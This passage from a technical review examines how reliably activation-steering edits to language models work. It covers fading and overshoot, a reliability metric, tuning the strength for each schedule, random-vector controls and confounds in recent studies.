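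The paper reports that the network has an advantage in conversations, where an instruction given once tends to lose its effect as the text grows. The network can apply the instruction afresh at every token, so distance from the start is less of a problem. But it was trained only on single-turn responses. By the tenth turn, the hidden states reflect a long exchange unlike anything in training, so the direction the network produces may be less suitable and its effect may differ from earlier turns. Besides the instruction, the network attends directly to only the 16 most recent edited states. Information about how strong the concept was several turns ago can reach it only through the current hidden state.

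The obvious way to fix such a mismatch is to train on longer examples. For a fixed vector, the equivalent is to choose the layer and strength by testing on whole conversations instead of first replies.

### Fading and loss of fluency

A success rate that combines fluency with the presence of the concept can fall because either one declines, and the two problems need opposite remedies. In the 20-turn test, every reply under the system prompt stayed fluent, but by the end 29% no longer showed the concept. Repeating the instruction might restore it. Under contrastive activation addition, the concept appeared about as often at the end as at the start, but the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13%. A stronger or more frequent edit would probably reduce fluency further.

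Linear-AcT shows why it helps to look at individual replies. At the end, 59% of its replies were on concept and 76% were fluent, but only 37% were both. The method weakened unevenly, with most replies losing either the concept (39%) or fluency (22%) but not both. That 22% makes up nearly all of the 24% of replies that were not fluent.

The fluency ratings deserve some caution. In a separate study of single replies, Xenos and colleagues asked 23 people to rate the same texts as the judge. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.55 for the concept but only 0.19 for fluency. The fluency correlation was low partly because people gave most replies the top score. The judge was stricter, mainly because it gave a 1 where people gave a 2. A threshold of 1 treats those two scores the same, which removes much of the difference. Strictness alone also can't explain why the same judge found so many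 more broken replies at the end than at the start.

### Overshoot

An edit overshoots when it pushes the concept further than intended. A reply about bread might mention the sea once, which was the aim, or turn every sentence into a description of an island. Both replies would count as on concept in the 20-turn test, because any rating of 1 or more is a success and the scale stops at 2.

The concept judge also had instructions to ignore grammar and coherence, so a loop of words about islands could still get a high concept rating. Xenos and colleagues attribute the collapse of contrastive activation addition to such repetition loops. Some of the method's steady 50% on concept may therefore come from overshoot.

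An edit that responds to the reading can overshoot for a different reason, because its effect arrives one token late. Suppose each edit pushes the next reading by κ times the current shortfall from the target. Measured from the value at which it settles, the shortfall e then follows

e(t+1) = (φ − κ)·e(t)

With φ at 0.9 and κ at 0.2, the shortfall shrinks by 30% at each token. With κ at 1.5, the shortfall changes sign at each token, going from 1 to −0.6 and then to 0.36, so the text alternates between too little of the concept and too much. With κ above 1.9, the swings grow. The stability condition in *Right Token, Right Time* prevents these swings for its controller by keeping the immediate correction no larger than φ. The calculation again assumes that the linear equation holds, and swings in real text can't grow without limit.

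Averages can hide overshoot. If the target reading is 2, and five replies score 4 while five score 0, the average is 2, the same as if all ten replies had hit the target. Reporting the spread of readings at each turn, and the share above an upper limit, would distinguish the two cases.

### Recovery while the edit is still on

A model may return to its normal behaviour even while the edit continues. Suppose someone asks for a bread recipe while a vector pushes the model towards fishing. The model writes three sentences about trout, then "But back to the bread," and gives a sensible recipe. This is recovery if the vector is still being added at every token. After a one-time edit, the same change would be ordinary fading, since nothing keeps pushing the model towards fishing.

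In the linear equation with fixed values, constant editing from an unedited start raises the average shift to a plateau, where it stays. If the shift rises and then falls back, either the push g has weakened or the text has lowered β₀, the level to which the reading would settle without edits. Both are plausible. The text might lower β₀ because off-topic sentences make a correction more likely, since models learn from text in which people return to the subject. The push might weaken because later layers counteract the added vector more strongly in some contexts than in others.

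To detect recovery, a researcher has to record the reading before each edit, because the reading after a set-value edit always equals the target. With set-value edits, a researcher can also detect recovery from the size of the corrections. If they shrink and then grow, the text moved towards the concept and then away from it.

The cause is harder to establish. In the persistence test by Liu and colleagues, opposing text weakened every method, which shows that context can reduce the effect of steering while it is still active. But the researchers supplied that text, whereas recovery in the stricter sense starts in the model's own output. A test for such recovery has to keep the user's messages the same and free of requests to return to the subject. It also has to score each sentence, because with one rating per reply, a reply that is half about trout and half about bread may score the same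 as one that mixes them throughout.

A behaviour can also return in a form that the score doesn't count. In one of Vitenko's worked examples, the edited model still checked its result, but without a word such as "Wait". In a related test that blocked the doubt words themselves, the model checked its work in Chinese. On competition problems, the full-strength edit made Qwen3-1.7B switch into Chinese in 37% of its answers. The doubt count includes only English words, so any checks in those passages would be left out and the steering would look successful.

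This may not be recovery, because a large vector could make Chinese more likely as a side effect unrelated to checking. The paragraph-by-paragraph results are probably less affected, since most of those questions were school-level word problems. But a count of marker words can stay at zero for 50 paragraphs whether the model has stopped checking or only words its checks differently. To find out, someone would have to read the answers or have a judge label each check by what it does in the solution, whatever its language.

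## Testing which schedule is more reliable

The reliability of a schedule is the share of inputs on which the concept changes as intended while the answer stays fluent and on task. For N inputs,

R = (1/N) Σ cᵢ fᵢ tᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the concept in answer i reaches the intended range, fᵢ is 1 if the answer is fluent, and tᵢ is 1 if it does what the user asked. Each is 0 otherwise, so an answer counts only if it passes all three checks. Reliability can't be calculated from the pass rates for the separate checks. If 80% of answers pass each check, reliability is 80% when the same answers fail all three, but 40% when no answer fails more than one.

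Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used a similar definition to label 1.4 million edited answers as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt coherently). They left out cases where the unedited answer already showed the concept, because an edit that did nothing would have been labeled successful.

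### Equal averages, different failures

The table gives invented results for two schedules on five inputs. Each number is the change in a concept score, and the aim is a rise of 2 to 7 points.

| Input | Schedule A | Schedule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +6 |
| 2 | +2 | +5 |
| 3 | +3 | +5, but the text loops |
| 4 | +4 | 0 |
| 5 | +3 | −1 |
| Average change | +3 | +3 |
| Reliability | 100% | 40% |

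An average improvement can hide failures on individual samples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports vectors that raised the average gap between the model's scores for the wanted and unwanted answers, even though the gap moved in the opposite direction for 29% to 43% of the samples.

Averages over concepts can also hide poor results on particular kinds of concept. On Gemma2-2B, the ten concepts on which Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors did worst had overall scores of 0 or 0.1 out of 2. Eight of them concerned programming code and two concerned mathematics. The average over 500 concepts would therefore tell a reader little about how well the vectors steer towards code.

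### Why one shared strength misleads

For Gemma, Gao and colleagues set maximum strengths ranging from 3 for editing all tokens to 50 for editing the last prompt token. If every schedule were tested at a strength of 5, the edit to the whole prompt would be at its maximum, the edits to the last prompt token and to the generated tokens would be at a tenth of theirs, and the edit to all tokens would be well above its own. A reader would probably conclude from such a test that editing the last prompt token does little and that editing every token ruins the text, but the choice of strength could explain both results.

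A stronger edit can also produce less of the concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts that as strength increases, the probability of most words that fit the concept rises to a peak and then falls. Fan and colleagues found that the success rate for whole answers also rose and then fell. The range of useful strengths differed greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. When two schedules are compared at the same strength, one may not have reached its peak while the other has passed it.

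Using the same edit strength for every schedule is reasonable when the comparison is only about timing, as in the matched-budget tests in *Right Token, Right Time*. But this doesn't show how well each schedule works at its own best strength.

### What the four-schedule experiment found

Gao and colleagues set these limits where most outputs began to break, and tested 25 strengths up to that point. Every schedule therefore fails on many inputs near the top of its range. The limits don't show how many answers succeed at lower strengths.

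The experiment tested a theory about why the same steering vector works on some inputs and not on others. For each test question, the researchers estimated the direction from the model's ordinary answer to one expressing the concept. They split the steering vector into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it, then shrank the perpendicular part in steps. When they kept more of the perpendicular part, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the text also broke down at lower strengths.

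They present this trade-off under all four schedules. Wherever they applied the edit, the part of the vector that made the concept appear sooner also made the text unstable sooner. They used these results to check that the theory holds for different token positions and did not rank the schedules by reliability.

Their steerability score wouldn't rank the schedules fairly. It measures how fast the share of successful answers rises with strength, divided by the length of the vector. Suppose the success rate climbs steadily to a maximum of 60%, at strength 3 under one schedule and at strength 50 under another. The first schedule's score is then about 17 times the second's, although both have the same maximum success rate.

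### Tuning each schedule separately

A fair test uses separate inputs for making the vector, choosing the strength and measuring the result. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a study of how to search for steering settings, uses 128, 32 and 32 pairs of examples per behaviour, respectively. Each schedule should get the same number of candidate strengths, spread from no visible effect to clear collapse. One way to do this is to test the same fractions of each schedule's limit. On Gemma, 10% of the limit is a strength of 0.3 when the edit applies to all tokens and 5 when it applies to the last prompt token.

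There is no obvious way to choose the steering strength from the vector itself, so it has to be chosen by generating answers at different strengths and scoring them. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, across 50 behaviours, the distance between the average states with and without the behaviour did not predict how well steering worked.

Choosing the edit's strength on the test inputs can inflate the result by more than the difference between schedules. Bao and colleagues' whole-sequence vectors on Qwen2.5-32B had an overall score of 0.798 when they chose the strength on half the instructions and tested on the other half, but 0.952 when they chose it on all the test instructions. That difference of 0.154 is larger than the 0.130 advantage of their prompt-only vectors over whole-sequence vectors on the same model.

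The tuning set also has to be large enough. Bao and colleagues used only ten instructions per concept, five for choosing the strength and five for testing. For one kind of vector on Gemma2-9B, the score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906 depending on how the instructions were divided.

Choosing the best strength for each input after seeing the answers is even more generous. Fan and colleagues use this as an upper bound, counting a prompt as a success if any tested strength works. With 45 strengths and an independent 5% chance of success at each, 90% of prompts would succeed at least once. Results at different strengths aren't independent in practice, but a schedule tested at more strengths would still have an advantage.

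For the final comparison, both schedules should run on the same inputs. With 32 test inputs, a success rate of 80% has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 14 percentage points. Suppose that on 200 inputs, schedule A alone succeeds on 30 and schedule B alone on 14. A's success rate is then 8 points higher, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 14 points. If the model samples its words at random, it should also write several answers per input, since a single failure may be due to chance.

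### Comparing whole curves

If each schedule is tested at only one tuned strength, the ranking can depend on the strengths chosen. It is better to test each schedule across the range of strengths and plot control against quality. Suppose that when 95% of answers are fluent and on task, schedule A gets the concept into 60% of them and schedule B into 50%. When only 75% are fluent and on task, A reaches 65% and B 85%. A is then better for someone who can't accept many damaged answers, and B for someone who needs strong control. Zhu and Zhu plotted such curves for one-token, five-token and constant edits on one model and one task.

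Reliability should have its own curve, plotted against edit strength, because the control–quality plot doesn't show whether the same answers pass both checks. If two schedules have equally high peaks, the one with the broader peak is easier to use, because a small error in the strength lowers reliability less.

### A random vector at the same tokens

The next step is to repeat the test with random vectors of the same length at the same tokens. If a random vector damages the text at the same strength, the damage comes from the size of the change rather than from the concept. If it also raises the concept score, the score is measuring something other than the concept. Several random vectors are better than one, because a single one may happen to affect the concept.

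A set-value edit needs a different control, because its size changes from token to token. The researcher can record the size of each correction and apply changes of the same size in a random direction. (A vector for an unrelated concept is a useful second control, since a model may be less sensitive to random directions than to ones it uses.)

Gao and colleagues used random directions to check their geometry. They measured a loss that is low when the model tends to produce a target answer and avoid its original one. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the direction found by optimisation, but by only 1.59 along a random direction. In this control, they edited all prompt tokens and did not compare schedules.

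Reversing the vector is another useful check. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average score for invented facts of 1.86 without an edit and about 2.08 with steering either towards invention or away from it. Testing only the steering towards invention would have looked like successful control. For sycophancy, by contrast, the score rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without an edit and 2.77 with positive steering.

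### Following the effect through the answer

A single score for the whole answer can't show when the concept appears or disappears. A judge who has read the user's request should therefore score the beginning, middle and end separately, rating only the marked passage each time. Dividing answers into thirds is convenient, but fixed windows, such as tokens 1 to 100 and 401 to 500, make schedules easier to compare, because the last third of a 90-token answer starts at token 61 and that of a 900-token answer starts at token 601. Only long answers reach the late windows, so the results should also include the number of answers in each window.

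Early measurements may predict much of the outcome. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether an answer would be under-steered, successful or over-steered, using hidden states from no more than the first six generated tokens. For difference-of-averages vectors, its macro-F1 score, which weights the three outcomes equally and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. The first two tokens accounted for more than three-quarters of the classifier's total input importance. But the edits were applied at every step and each answer had only one label, so the results don't show whether the effect would have lasted without further edits.

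A researcher can test whether the effect outlasts the edit by stopping the edit midway. For example, after 200 tokens with the edit applied at every step, the model writes one set of continuations with the edit on and another with it off, keeping the cache in both. If 80% of the continuations show the concept with the edit on, 70% with it off and 10% in a run that was never edited, most of the effect outlasts the edit. If the share falls to 15% when the edit stops, the concept depends on continued editing. This test doesn't show whether a lasting effect comes from the cache or from the text already written, which requires the swaps described earlier.

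The last step, a fixed-text replay, can help explain individual failures. If an answer lacks the concept and the edit barely changed any token's probability, the edit was probably too weak for that input. If the probabilities changed a lot but the concept still didn't appear, a stronger edit may only do damage. The replay should include answers written under each schedule, because each schedule favours different words.

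Fan and colleagues made their predictions by replaying the first few generated tokens and comparing hidden states across layers with and without the edit. The direction of the difference was more informative than its size. A replay for comparing schedules should therefore record both.

### Confounds that remain

A vector made for one schedule may bias a comparison towards that schedule. Bao and colleagues avoided this by training separate vectors for the prompt and for the whole sequence. Their comparison shows which combination of vector and schedule works better. To isolate the effect of the schedule, a researcher can apply each vector under both schedules and check whether the same schedule works better with both vectors.

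The ranking of positions can also depend on how the vector was made. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studies how models choose which letter marks the correct answer when they write a multiple-choice question. With a difference-of-averages vector, editing the second-to-last token changed that letter from A to B more effectively than editing the last token. With a vector from a classifier, the gap between the two positions was smaller and the edits were less stable.

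A longer answer is more likely both to mention the concept and to break down. If each stretch of 100 tokens has a 10% chance of falling into a loop, 10% of 100-token answers will fail, compared with 41% of 500-token answers. Bao and colleagues note that their language model judge tended to favour longer answers. Reporting answer lengths and scoring the same number of tokens from each answer would make this bias easier to see.

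A reliability test should count answers that never end as failures. *How Far Can You Steer?* compared 288 sets of answers, each with one unedited answer and one steered in each direction. It removed 12 sets before judging because at least one answer in each still hadn't ended at 4,096 tokens. Removing them is defensible when comparing the content of finished answers, but leaving them out of a reliability score would hide a specific weakness. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven from steering away from refusal and five from steering towards invented facts.

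The judge may also pass an output that merely mentions the concept. Gao and colleagues instructed their judge to count an output as successful if it "contains or relates to the target concept". If the target is C++ syntax and a user asks for a bread recipe, two tidy sentences about C++ syntax could pass. The judge's labels matched a human's on 94% of 102 outputs, but the human followed the same rules. The judge in Fan and colleagues' study also had to check that the answer coherently addressed the prompt, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

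Short outputs can favour either kind of schedule, because a test that stops early may miss the fading of a one-time edit or the damage that builds up under an every-step edit. Gao and colleagues stopped at 32 tokens, and Bao and colleagues stopped at 128 in their main test. Braun and colleagues limited their summaries to 50, 150 or 300 tokens, depending on the source. Zhu and Zhu ran much longer formatting tests, but they still call for longer outputs and for tasks that need control at several stages.

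### Do studies of individual inputs vary the tokens?

Research from 2025 and 2026 has examined why the same edit works on some inputs and fails on others, but it has mostly varied factors other than the schedule. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines the examples used to make the vector. When the differences between their hidden states pointed in similar directions, the vector had a larger average effect and moved fewer inputs the wrong way. *Where to Steer* (2026) chooses the layer separately for each input and reports the share of inputs that respond. Fan and colleagues varied the concept, prompt, model, vector and strength, but always edited at every generation step.

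Increasing the strength of an edit isn't enough to make it reliable. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths didn't work on about a quarter of the prompts. A strength of 8 almost always changed the model's measured preference, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. Many of those changes would count as failures under the definition of reliability used here.

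Two of the studies vary the position of the edit. The multiple-choice study compares only two neighbouring tokens, and it counts how many items change, which doesn't measure the quality of the text. Gao and colleagues tested four schedules, but their analysis of individual inputs used edits to all prompt tokens. In that analysis, questions that need a similar change in hidden state were no more likely than others to respond at a similar strength (correlation −0.034).

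Bao and colleagues come closest to comparing the spread of results under one-time and every-step editing, although they measured it across concepts rather than inputs. On Qwen2.5-32B, editing only the prompt raised the average overall score but barely changed its standard deviation, which was 0.360 for prompt-only vectors and 0.371 for whole-sequence vectors with trained strength. The standard deviation for written instructions was 0.240.

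None of these results compares a one-time edit with an every-step edit on each input while also checking quality. Gao and colleagues' experiment could provide a first estimate, because they labelled outputs from five questions for each of 100 concepts under every schedule. Counting the successes at each strength with the full steering vector would give four reliability curves, although only for 32-token outputs and with a lenient judge.
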